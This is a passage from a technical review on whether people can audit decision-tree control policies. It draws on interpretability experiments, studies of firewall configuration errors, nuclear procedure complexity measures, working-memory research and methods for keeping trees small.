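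An operator can find a rule convincing without knowing what the policy does when the rule doesn't apply. In the original cooling tree, the rule "if the room is above 27 °C and the outside air is above 20 °C, run at 100%" sounds better reasoned than "if the room is above 27 °C, run at 100%", because warm outside air is a good reason to cool harder. But the longer rule doesn't cover hot rooms on cool days, which is where the tree goes wrong.

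This evidence counts against the assumption that the shortest rules are always the best to show people. Operators can learn from extra conditions when a rule applies and get some idea of why. But a preference for longer rules doesn't show that they help anyone predict a controller's behaviour. A path of 18 tests in a distilled tree can look thorough when many of the tests only approximate a decision boundary in small steps.

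A plant could test its operators' understanding directly with the comparison that Ai and colleagues used. One group of operators would watch the controller run for a few days, and another would also study its tree. Both groups would then predict the controller's actions in unfamiliar states without looking at the tree. If the second group did no better, the tree would still be useful for looking up decisions, but studying it would not have helped the operators learn how the controller behaves.

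## Finding faults in a rule set, in the laboratory and at work

Operators who can predict a controller's actions may still not notice when one is wrong. To find a fault such as the one in the original cooling tree, they have to know what the action should have been and look in the right place. Tracing a decision requires neither, because they only have to follow the current readings through the tree to an action.

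Looking in the right place gets harder as the tree grows. Suppose an auditor has time to read 20 leaves of a 100-leaf tree, picked at random. If one leaf holds an absurd action, the chance of reading it is 20%. If the fault shows only in a comparison of two particular leaves, the chance of having read both is

20/100 × 19/99 ≈ 3.8%,

and reading 50 leaves raises it only to about 25%. A real auditor would start with the states that seem most dangerous, but choosing them takes knowledge of the plant more than skill at reading trees. Even a small tree can hide a fault: a solver found a losing position in a 31-node Pong tree that had earned a perfect score.

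### Seeing inside a model and missing its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing how a model works helps people catch its errors, in four experiments with 3,800 online workers. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a formula that added up weighted features. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, and only the presentation of the formula varied. Some people saw a version with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one with eight. Within each group, some could see the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the prediction.

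The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, people with a model guessed what it would predict for each of 12 new apartments, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual: each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The formula ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it valued the three-bathroom apartment at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom.

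People who saw the weights of the two-input formula were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its advice no more closely than people given the eight-input version with hidden weights, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). On the two-bathroom apartment, people with a model did worse on average than people without one, and seeing the weights made their estimates even worse.

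| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Correcting large errors when the weights were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to typical US levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing any model | No difference found |
| 4 | 800 | Two-input formula only; half the participants got a warning about odd apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

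Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes: information overload, where a display full of numbers distracts people from the apartment itself, and anchoring, where people stay close to a figure they already have in mind. People without the weights guessed that the model would price the odd apartment low, and this guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People with the weights had correctly worked out that the model would price it high, and they stayed near that price. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing stage, yet visible weights still made people worse at correcting the errors unless they had the warning. Overload is therefore better supported than anchoring, but it remains an inference because the researchers did not measure where people looked.

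The third experiment suggests that control-room operators should decide what they would do before they see the controller's action, and perhaps before they study its policy. In a pilot, people who had seen the two-input formula gave first estimates for apartments that were close to its predictions, even when they had not yet seen those predictions, presumably because they had absorbed the weights. An operator who learns a controller's policy well could likewise come to share its errors.

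These results come from laypeople using a formula, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that results might differ for trees, rule lists or expert users. A tree that displays only the current path shows fewer numbers than an eight-input formula with all its weights, although a path of 18 tests is still a lot to read. Operators also know their plant much better than most people know the New York property market.

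The researchers could tell from the weights that the formula overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design the odd apartments. Searching a formula for cases where it will fail is much like auditing a policy before start-up, whereas judging apartments one at a time is closer to supervising a running plant. A readable policy may therefore help an engineer who has time to look for faults, but distract an operator who has to judge the current action.

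### Errors in firewall rules

Firewalls offer evidence about people who maintain rule sets for a living. A firewall controls which traffic may enter or leave a computer network. Administrators write its rules by hand (for example, "allow web traffic from anywhere to this server"), and the firewall normally applies the first rule that matches. Companies seldom let outsiders see these rules, but Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, obtained two collections from organisations that wanted an audit.

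Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, measured the complexity of a rule set as

RC = rules + objects + i(i − 1)/2,

where objects are the named machines and groups of machines that the rules refer to, and i is the number of network connections, or interfaces, on the firewall. The last term counts the pairs of interfaces that traffic can pass between. Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, replaced this with

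FC = rules × interfaces + objects,

partly because the old measure gave too little weight to interfaces. For firewalls made by Cisco, which store their rules differently, FC is the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50 for standard text.

| | 2004 study | 2010 study |
|---|---|---|
| Rule sets | 37 from Check Point firewalls | 54 from Check Point and 30 from Cisco firewalls |
| Period of collection | 2000–2001 | 2003–2005 |
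| Types of error checked | 12 | 36 |
| Types of error expected | ln(RC) + 1.5 | 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10 |
| Increase for ten times the complexity | 2.3 types (19% of the list) | 8 types (22% of the list) |

A Check Point firewall with the median values in the later study (79 rules, 572 objects and 4 interfaces) has an FC of 888, so the formula predicts about 14 of the 36 types of error. The prediction is rough, since at an FC of 1,000 the range within one standard deviation of Wool's fit is about 8 to 21 errors. Some of the errors were serious, and more than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that let some machines send any kind of traffic to any destination. In the 2004 study, every firewall with three errors or fewer had an RC below 100, but two other firewalls with an RC below 100 had at least six errors each.

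Wool (2006) blamed human limits, writing on a mailing list about firewalls that "we people just can't wrap our heads around the complexity of big firewall configs". The correlation does not prove this, because both studies count each type of error once, however many rules contain it, and a larger rule set has more chances to contain each type. If every rule had a 1% chance of containing each of the 36 errors, ten rules would contain 3.4 types on average and a hundred rules about 23, even if the administrators were equally careful with every rule. Large rule sets may also be older and have passed through more hands. Auditors should expect to find more kinds of fault in a large rule set, but it is less clear that dividing the same rules among several firewalls, as Wool recommends, would remove many of them.

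*Towards Quantification of Firewall Policy Complexity* proposes asking people whether a policy seems more complex when it has more rules, more conflicts between rules, or less structure. The answers would help in choosing a measure of complexity, but would not show which of these properties leads to mistakes.

Better software prevented some errors without anyone having to read the rules more carefully. In the 2004 study, firewalls running newer software versions, which had safer default settings, averaged 7.2 errors, compared with 9.6 for those running older versions. The 2010 study counted only errors in rules that administrators had written themselves, and newer versions made no significant difference to those.

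Both samples probably lean towards badly configured firewalls, since the organisations were paying for audits. Wool co-founded a company that sells firewall-auditing software, and so has a commercial interest in the finding that firewalls need auditing.

Wool may still have missed many faults, because an outsider cannot tell what each firewall was supposed to do. Without knowing which machines were web servers, Wool counted an error only if web traffic from outside could reach more than 256 addresses, since few networks have that many web servers. This test would have missed a rule that exposed one wrong machine. Similarly, an outside auditor of a plant can check that cooling never falls as the room warms, but only someone who knows the equipment can say that 70% is too little when one of the fans is worn.

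### XCON and its 6,200 rules

XCON, also known as R1, was an expert system, a program that applies rules written by people. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to turn customers' orders into complete specifications for VAX computers. According to the lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and saved the company an estimated $25 million a year. If that accuracy applied to all the orders, 1,600 to 4,000 of them contained a mistake.

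*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week. The system still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it. A distilled tree that scores well in a simulator could also become hard to maintain.

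XCON's rules were probably harder to edit than a tree with the same number of leaves. The rules built up each specification in a shared working memory, so one rule's result could determine which rules applied next. In a tree, changing the action at a leaf affects only the states that reach that leaf. But a simple change to the policy can still require many changes to the tree. In the staircase tree that switches a pump on when y is greater than x, an engineer who wanted the pump to start only when y exceeds x by 0.1 would have to move all 25 horizontal cuts, but with an oblique split they would only have to change one number.

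DEC's staff also had an advantage over plant operators, because a wrong specification presumably came to light when someone tried to build the computer. This gave the maintainers a steady supply of known faults to work from, whereas an operator gets no feedback about states that the plant has never been in.

### Emergency procedures in nuclear control rooms

Crews in nuclear power plants follow written procedures in an emergency. At each step they check something, and the result determines what they do or which step they go to next, so a procedure is much like a rule list with jumps. Jinkyun Park, Wondea Jung and colleagues at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute have developed measures of how complex these procedures are and compared those measures with the performance of trained operators in simulators.

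Park, Jeong and Jung (2004), in *A study on the identification of cognitive complexity factors*, looked for the mental demands behind step complexity, their earlier measure for scoring individual steps of a procedure. The measure uses entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of items in each class. In a simplified example, a step with eight different actions has an entropy of 3 bits, and one with sixteen different actions has 4. If the eight actions are four pairs of identical actions, the entropy is 2 bits. Unlike a node count, such a measure therefore rises slowly with length and is lower when actions repeat.

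Park and Jung, in *A study on the development of a novel task complexity measure*, introduced TACOM (short for "task complexity") to score whole emergency tasks. Ham, Park and Jung (2011), in *Extension of TACOM to the complexity of tasks designed for abnormal situations*, worked on applying it beyond emergencies. TACOM combines five sub-measures, which cover the amount of information to process, the number of actions, the logic that connects them, the knowledge of the plant that the task assumes, and the amount of judgement it leaves to the operator. Counting nodes in a tree doesn't measure the last two. For example, "is the load above 40 kW?" and "is the load abnormal?" would each count as one test, but the second leaves the operator to decide what is abnormal.

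TACOM scores partly predict how long crews take. In *A study on the validity of a task complexity measure*, Park and Jung (2008) compared the scores with response times at two plants during a simulated rupture of a steam generator tube, an accident in which reactor coolant leaks into the steam circuit. Average completion times correlated strongly with the scores. Workload also appears to rise with the scores, as 18 operators who rated 23 emergency tasks generally found the higher-scoring tasks more demanding. In *An Analytic Method to Estimate Task Execution Time based on Task Complexity*, Jung and Park propose using the score to estimate how long a task will take, because field data are scarce and current estimates depend heavily on expert judgement.

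Averages hide differences between crews, so a good prediction of the average does not guarantee that a slow crew will finish in time. Still, these results make it more likely that professionals would also experience the delays found in the laboratory experiments on animal trees and alien rule sets. They are much weaker evidence about finding faults, because the crews were following procedures that other people had already checked, and a short completion time does not show that a crew would have noticed a wrong step.

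### Network engineers and distilled trees

There is very little evidence that real operators can find faults in distilled policies. Two projects, Metis and Trustee, set out to give network engineers readable trees, but in both cases the researchers read the trees themselves.

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* uses a method called Metis to distill a neural network into a decision tree. The network chooses among six bitrates for streaming video. The tree could reach 1,000 leaves, and pruning it to 200 lowered the viewing-quality score by less than 0.6%. The paper shows only the top four layers, which hold at most 15 of the pruned tree's 399 nodes.

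Those few nodes showed that the policy depended heavily on the bitrate of the previous piece of video. When the researchers redesigned the neural network to give that input a more direct effect on the output, the network's average score rose by 5.1%.

However, they found a fault in the policy by counting how often the network chose each bitrate. It almost never chose two of the middle ones, as earlier researchers had also noticed. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice was always 2,850, but the network chose it only 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. The tree had copied this behaviour. This kind of fault is hard to find by reading leaves, because each choice of 1,850 or 4,300 can look reasonable alone, but a count of actions makes it obvious.

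The tree was more helpful for the repair. The researchers added more examples of the neglected bitrates to the training records and refitted the tree, which takes less than a minute, while retraining the network could have taken hours or days. The new tree scored about 1% higher than the network on average. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* also claims that operators could easily spot the rare wrong explanation, but it describes no experiment in which operators tried.

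Trustee is a similar method for models that classify network traffic, for instance as harmless or as an attack. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) used it on a classifier for 13 kinds of attack and got an 899-node tree that they found largely impossible to understand. They then kept only the three branches that covered the most data. The first test in this smaller tree separated one attack, Heartbleed, from everything else by the size of the server's largest reply.

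Heartbleed makes a server send back more of its memory than it should, so large replies are a plausible sign of it. But the researchers suspected that the classifier had learned quirks of the training data. In the raw records, they found that the attacker had never closed the connection between messages, which also gave these attacks unusual timing. They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection, and the classifier missed every one. The small tree gave them a good place to start, but they also needed to know how the attack works, examine the original data and run a new test.

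Cutting a tree to its most common branches is a sensible way to look for faults that affect many decisions. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the rarer branches often reflect accidents of the training data and can be ignored when explaining a model's main decisions. But in a controller, the rare branches may contain the dangerous actions. If hot rooms on cool days were uncommon, cutting the tree this way could remove the leaf that makes the original cooling tree faulty.

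Another of their examples shows why an audit should examine the policy that will run. A neural network distinguished traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts it, from other traffic. Trustee produced a tree with three tests and four leaves that matched the network on every test case. The tree used three bytes that had nothing to do with whether the traffic was encrypted. When the researchers altered those bytes in the VPN samples, the tree would have misclassified all of those samples, but the network's accuracy did not change because the network could rely on other irrelevant bytes. Removing the fault visible in the tree would therefore not have fixed the network.

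Jacobs and colleagues call for user studies with network operators and security experts. These studies may be hard to arrange while few operators work with learned systems. Willinger, Gupta and colleagues write in *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)* that network operators remain very reluctant to deploy such systems, mainly because they would have to trust models they do not understand.

In the experiment closest to a fault-finding test with a distilled controller, graduate students checked a 15-node cart-pole tree for symmetries that a good controller should have. But the students were told which property to check, and an auditor usually has to work that out. None of these studies measured how long operators took to find a planted fault in trees of different sizes, so none can show at what size operators stop finding faults.

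## Whether a numerical size limit can be set

Without a measured limit, some researchers who want readable trees have borrowed one from memory experiments or a rule of thumb for Fortran programs, and others want the tree to fit on a sheet of paper. A limit can be worked out for a particular task and amount of time, but the results for a single reader range from about ten leaves to no limit on leaves.

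### Seven items, or four

The best-known number is seven, which comes from "Miller's law", the idea that an average person can keep only about seven chunks in working memory. *Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) cites this law in recommending trees with a depth of two, which have at most seven nodes, and combines several of them to cover different parts of the data.

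In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller did not propose a law, and suspected that the sevens recurring across three kinds of experiment were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". In one kind, people sorted single tones or lines into categories they had learned, and could use only about five to nine categories reliably. In another, they repeated lists of words or digits and managed about seven items. In the third, they judged at a glance how many objects were in a small group. Decades later, Miller told a fellow psychologist that even in 1954 one measure of memory had come out at only about four, according to *George Miller's magical number of immediate memory in retrospect* (Cowan, 2015).

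Cowan's review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), puts the limit at three to five chunks. The question is still open. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) ran five experiments to compare a four-unit model with a seven-unit one. If four were a limit on nodes, the largest tree that fit would be a single test with two leaves.

But both numbers count chunks, and a chunk is whatever the person already knows as a unit. The letters FBICIAUSA are nine items to someone who doesn't recognise them and three to someone who knows the American abbreviations. Similarly, an experienced operator may remember a whole branch of a tree as "free cooling", so a limit on chunks can't be converted into a limit on nodes. People in the list experiments also had to answer from memory, whereas an auditor can keep looking at the tree.

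### Five to nine conditions

Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, write that people can understand rules with a Boolean complexity of up to 5–9, depending on their ability. Boolean complexity is the number of conditions in the shortest equivalent formula, counting repeats. For example, "A and B, or A and not B" has a complexity of 1 because it reduces to A, while "A and B, or not A and not B" can't be shortened and has a complexity of 4.

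Nemecek and colleagues attribute this limit to Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), but that paper doesn't state a limit. In Feldman's experiments, 215 people learned to recognise invented species of amoeba from three or four yes-or-no features, such as whether the nuclei were large. They saw examples and non-examples together for 10 to 20 seconds and then classified amoebas from memory. Accuracy fell steadily as complexity increased, with no cutoff at five, nine or any other number.

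These experiments tested how well people could discover a rule in a few seconds and remember it, which is much harder than reading a printed rule. The experiments are more relevant to learning a whole policy. The results suggest that people learn best what they can summarise briefly, as with the repaired cooling tree.

### Depths of three to five

Many researchers cap the tree's depth. The Ms. Pac-Man tree printed in *ReShap* had a depth of three, which allows 8 leaves. Nemecek and colleagues chose four, which allows 16, partly so the tree would fit on a printed A4 page and partly to keep enough records in each leaf. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) allows up to 32 rules with five conditions each, equivalent to a depth of five. It bases this limit on "cognitive simplicity", an idea from research on how consumers choose products. The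 number of conditions shoppers use in their own decisions is weak evidence of how many an engineer can check in someone else's.

These caps are reasonable for a diagram in a paper, but they are not limits on what people can follow. In the animal-tree survey, respondents traced paths of up to seven tests with few mistakes.

### McCabe's limit of ten

Software engineers have a similar rule. In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) proposed scoring a program module by the number of yes-or-no tests in it plus one, and keeping the score to 10 or less. A binary tree with K leaves has K − 1 tests, so its score is K. McCabe's limit would allow 10 leaves, or 19 nodes, and the power-grid tree would exceed it tenfold.

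McCabe was mainly worried about testing. A 50-line program with 25 "if" statements in a row can have 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, different paths, because each statement doubles the number. The branches of a decision tree never rejoin, so 25 tests give only 26 paths. McCabe had some evidence that more complex code is less reliable. In a set of 24 troublesome subroutines from a graphics system, the ranking by complexity score closely matched the programmers' ranking by reliability. But that comparison gave no specific support for a limit of 10, which McCabe called "reasonable, but not magical".

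McCabe also let programmers exceed the limit for a long list of independent cases. A 1996 testing guide from NIST, the US standards agency, defends this exemption on the grounds that people can understand and maintain each case in isolation. The same is true of a tree's leaves if the auditor only has to judge them one at a time, but the fault in the cooling tree shows only when two leaves are compared.

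The guide's advice on using a limit may carry over better than the number itself. Teams with experienced staff and a thorough test plan have worked successfully with limits as high as 15, and the guide suggests that programmers either keep to the limit or explain in writing why they exceeded it. It also describes a developer who divided each score by the number of branches in a multiway decision, so that adding a ten-branch statement that did nothing could cut a score from 90 to 10. Developers could get around a limit on nodes in a similar way, because an oblique split on 50 sensors counts as one node.

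### Whether a policy has to fit in memory

Much of the work of auditing a policy does not require holding the whole policy in mind. This weakens the argument for a universal size limit, which assumes that auditors must hold the whole policy in mind and concludes that nobody can audit one above a certain size. The argument also assumes that people can hold only a few things in mind at once, which is well supported, whatever the exact number.

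An auditor with a printed tree can judge one leaf, tick it off and forget it, so the size of tree they can audit is limited by time rather than memory. Similarly, most people can multiply two six-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads, because on paper they don't have to remember the intermediate results.

Search tools save much of that time. According to *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), even finding the rules that share a set of conditions can become laborious and error-prone with more than a handful of rules, and lists of more than about ten can be "surprisingly daunting". A computer can search thousands of rules almost instantly. A search for every leaf that can apply above 27 °C and runs the cooling unit below 50% would find the faulty leaf however many leaves the tree had, but the auditor would still have to think of running that search.

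Diagrams also help because they keep related leaves close together and show where each branch leads. But a diagram with a thousand leaves does not fit legibly on one screen, so the reader has to remember some of what is out of view.

The second premise is more plausible when operators must predict a controller's actions without looking at its tree, which is the case the idea of a "cognitive window" applies to. It may also hold when several variables interact. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They showed people bar graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on others, and asked them to complete a description of the pattern. People had to consider all the variables together, so the problems were hard to split into smaller steps.

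People were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and with five variables they did no better than chance. The participants were 30 academics, whose comments on the four-way problems included "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" (University of Queensland, 2005).

An operator could therefore follow a path that tests five variables, one after another, and still be unable to picture how they jointly determine the output. Node counts don't measure this difficulty, since the 50-leaf staircase tree involves only two variables, while a tree with far fewer leaves could combine five. Halford's result is probably the best evidence for a fixed mental limit in auditing, but that limit applies to the number of interacting variables, not to tree size.

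### Working out a limit for a task

Time and accuracy are the main constraints if memory is not. Suppose an auditor reads every leaf of a tree, takes 20 seconds to decide whether each action is sensible, and has a 99% chance of being right about each leaf, independent of the others. Auditing K leaves then takes 20 × K seconds, and the chance of making no mistakes is 0.99 to the power of K.

| Leaves | Reading time | Chance of no mistake | Expected mistakes |
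|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 11 minutes | 72% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 33 minutes | 37% | 1 |
| 1,024 | 5.7 hours | 0.003% | 10 |

All three assumptions are illustrative. Twenty seconds is close to the time people took to classify an animal, but deciding whether an action is right for a plant is a different task and could easily take minutes. The 99% accuracy is a guess. If accuracy were 97.6%, as it was for those animal classifications, the chance of judging all 32 leaves correctly would drop from 72% to 46%. Mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because a tired auditor makes more of them towards the end, and someone who misunderstands one sensor may misjudge every leaf that depends on it.

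The last two columns may make large trees look worse than they are, because a mistake is not necessarily a missed fault. If only one of the 1,024 leaves is faulty, the auditor still has a 99% chance of catching it. Nearly all of the ten or so mistakes would be false alarms, which the auditor could recheck. A second reader would also help. If two people independently audited all 1,024 leaves, the chance that they never both misjudged the same leaf would be about 90%. The real benefit would be smaller, because a rule that sounds plausible to one engineer will often sound plausible to another.

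Dividing the time available by the time per check gives a size limit for each task. The next table again uses 20 seconds for each leaf or pair of leaves. For each test on a path, it uses about 6 seconds, which is the rough figure from the animal trees.

| What the reader has to do | Condition | Largest tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one decision shown on a screen | 5 minutes | Paths of 50 tests, any number of leaves |
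| Judge every leaf separately | One 8-hour day | 1,440 leaves |
| Compare every pair of leaves | One 8-hour day | 54 leaves |
| Judge every leaf with a 90% chance of no mistake | No time limit, 99% accuracy per leaf | 10 leaves |

The limit is much lower if an auditor has to compare pairs of leaves, because even 54 leaves make 1,431 pairs. A tree with 1,024 leaves makes 523,776 pairs, and comparing them all would take well over a year of full-time work. An auditor could raise the limit by comparing only neighbouring leaves.

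The limit in the last row depends almost entirely on the auditor's accuracy. If the auditor were right 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, the limit would rise from 10 leaves to 105. Clear variable names or a good checklist could therefore help as much as shrinking the tree. A plant could replace the assumed figures with its own by timing a few engineers as they check a sample of leaves, some with deliberate faults.

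### Gradual decline or a breaking point

Most of the evidence suggests that comprehension declines gradually as models grow, which makes a universal limit harder to defend than if comprehension collapsed at a certain size. Narayanan and colleagues found that almost every increase in the complexity of their rule sets made people slower, and Feldman's participants became steadily less accurate. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* takes it as obvious that a 5,000-node tree is harder to interpret than a 5-node one, but leaves open whether designers should first reduce the number of nodes or the average path length.

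Halford's five-variable problems look more like a breaking point, though accuracy had already dropped with four variables. Cowan reports that memory researchers disagree about whether working memory has a fixed number of places or is a resource that people can spread more and more thinly over extra items. A sudden failure is more likely under the first view.

Software engineers have argued for decades about whether there is a size beyond which errors become much more likely. The NIST guide states that there is such a point for complexity. Earlier researchers had proposed ideal sizes for program components, ranging from 25–80 lines to 877 lines. In *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software*, El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2000) looked for a threshold using four measures of component size on three systems, two in C++ and one in Java. They found none in any of the systems, and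 faults became more common as components grew. Programmers had made these faults, so the result is only indirect evidence about faults that readers miss.

El-Emam and colleagues also found that some of the supposed ideal sizes came from a mathematical error. Researchers had plotted faults per line against the number of lines, which tends to produce a downward slope even if size has no effect. A study of audits could make the same error. If readers missed exactly two faults in every tree, the number missed per 100 leaves would fall from 20 in a ten-leaf tree to 0.2 in a thousand-leaf tree, and the larger tree would look safer.

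A useful experiment would give operators trees for the same plant, doubling in size from, say, 8 to 1,024 leaves, each with one deliberate fault, and record how often they found the fault and how long they took. Each operator would need to work with several sizes, because if one person failed abruptly at 50 leaves and another at 200, averaging over many people could make the decline look smooth. The researchers would also need to vary the time allowed, because a deadline can itself cause an abrupt drop in performance. Someone who needs 11 minutes to read a tree may do well with 12 and badly with 6.

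### What standards and the law require

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety-related electronic systems, comes closest to setting a number. Part 7 (IEC, 2000) advises engineers to restrict each subprogram to a specified size, "typically two to four screen sizes". Part 3, which covers software, refers to this advice. Part 7 also advises keeping the number of possible paths through a module small, but doesn't say how small.

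At 50 lines to a screen and one node to a line, the power-grid tree's 199 nodes would just fit on four screens, while the largest liquid-cooling tree's 3,985 nodes would need about 80. But the advice applies to each subprogram, not to the whole policy. An engineer could cut the large tree into 20 pieces at arbitrary branches and stay within the typical size, but the policy would be no easier to understand. Shapiro's chess trees were readable because each piece answered a question that an expert had named.

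The second edition of Part 3 came out in 2010. The third, drafted as IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), was planned for publication in September 2026, so engineers should check which edition applies. The draft third edition of Part 1 clarifies how the standard's scope relates to artificial intelligence.

The European Union's AI Act sets no limit on the size of a model. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. High-risk systems include safety components used to manage road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. An ordinary office heating controller would probably not count as high-risk.

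The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these requirements to infrastructure systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so operators should check the current text for the binding date. Article 14 concerns what people understand about a system and does not require them to read its policy line by line. Giving operators a printout of a 3,291-node tree would not satisfy it. Thorough testing and training might give them much of the required understanding without a tree.

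## Keeping policies small and what it costs

An engineer may know how many leaves the auditors have time to check, but still needs a tree of that size that runs the plant well. The three ways to get one are pruning a large tree, training a tree under a size cap, and searching for the best tree of a given size. Each method guarantees something different. Some designs also have fewer nodes only because they move complexity into parts that the node count doesn't include.

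### Pruning a large tree

The simplest way to prune a tree is to cut off everything below a chosen depth. Each cut branch becomes a leaf holding the most common action among its training records. This guarantees a maximum depth but says nothing about how well the smaller tree will perform. Ringer and Tokic compared it with a method that removes tests wherever nearly all the records already share one action, and with a method of their own that checks the reward as it goes:

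1. Run the tree in the simulator and count how often it reaches each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes, and merge neighbouring leaves that hold the same action.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its average reward.
4. Keep the change if the reward is high enough. Otherwise undo it, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
5. Stop when no further removal passes the check.

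The reward each smaller tree must earn depends on what the previous tree earned. Suppose the original tree earns 200, and the engineer allows a drop of up to 10 (5% of 200) at each step and sets a floor of 160 (80% of 200). The first smaller tree must earn at least 190. If it earns 192, the next must earn at least 182. Without the floor, many small losses could add up to a large one.

This method guarantees a minimum measured reward but no particular tree size. Because the reward is measured on test runs, a poor tree can pass if the runs happen to be favorable. Pruning rarely visited nodes may also remove emergency actions, so the test runs should include emergencies.

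Checking the reward during pruning helped on most of the tasks, and it reduced a tree for balancing a pole on a cart to six leaves with no loss of reward. On the hardest tasks, the trees scored well below the network even before pruning. With at most 1,024 leaves, the half-cheetah tree scored 5,023, compared with the network's 8,898. A tree for a simulated walking robot scored 1,815, compared with the network's 3,917.

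In Lunar Lander, a simulated craft has to land gently by adjusting its engines. The network earned about 262 with continuous thrust, and the pruned trees gave an uneven curve:

| Leaves | Average reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | ±95.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | ±149.8 |
| 120 | 154.6 | ±146.3 |
| 116 | 137.9 | ±164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | ±91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | ±157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 | ±130.5 |

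The tree with 32 leaves earned 52 points more than the one with 120. Scores varied so much between landings that chance could explain this gap if each average came from about ten landings, but probably not if it came from a hundred. The improvement may also be real. Ringer and Tokic suggest that some branches fit noise in the training data, so removing them helps the tree perform better in new situations. Removing a node also changes which states the craft reaches next, which can change the value of the remaining branches. An engineer who stopped pruning at the first clear drop in reward would have missed the 32-leaf tree.

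Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as a stand-in for readability. They did not test whether people found the pruned trees easier to understand, and they note that a larger tree with clear variables could be more readable than a smaller one without them.

### Training under a size cap

*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) explains that a small tree that copies a neural network can waste its few leaves on states that contribute little to the reward. A tree trained directly on the task can settle on a simpler policy. Direct training is difficult because a small change to a tree's threshold can abruptly change the action in many states, whereas networks learn through many small adjustments to their weights.

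*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) avoids this problem by refitting the whole tree many times. Its method, DTPO, starts with a single leaf that chooses every action with equal probability. It runs this policy for 10,000 steps, and a helper network estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. DTPO then raises the target probabilities of the better actions, lowers those of the worse ones, and fits a new tree to these targets. After 1,500 rounds, each leaf keeps only its most probable action. The operator never needs the helper network, because the controller runs without it.

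DTPO guarantees the size cap but not the best tree within it. A refitted tree can even be worse than its predecessor, so the method discards any that fail to improve the training objective. Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER, allowing both at most 16 leaves. Higher scores are better in every row:

| Task | DTPO | VIPER | Better of two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 494 | 367 | 493 |
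| Swing the pole up, then balance it | 414 | 444 | 599 |
| Swing up a pendulum | −628 | −207 | −149 |
| Catch an antelope on a grid | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Cross a dangerous 3D grid | 49 | 0 | 53 |

VIPER did badly on the two grid tasks because the network it copied had failed to learn them. On the pendulum, it had a good network to copy and did much better than DTPO. Engineers who already have a good network therefore have no general reason to expect direct training to beat distillation.

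The number of leaves needed also varied with the task. In a separate experiment, four leaves were enough for nearly the best score at balancing the pole, and 16 were enough for the pendulum. For swinging the pole up, Vos and Verwer give 64 leaves in one place and at least 128 in another. They print a tree for this task, trained with a limit of 32 leaves, and concede that it may be too large to interpret completely. Parts of it are still easy to check, because its branches for a cart far to the left and far to the right mirror each other.

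*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2025) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a single decision tree much as one would train a neural network. SYMPOL scores every variable that a node could test and uses the one with the highest score, so the policy is always an ordinary axis-aligned tree. It treats these abrupt choices as smooth only when calculating the next adjustment. Engineers deploy the same tree they trained, which avoids the loss that comes from converting a network into a tree, but SYMPOL does not guarantee that the tree will be good.

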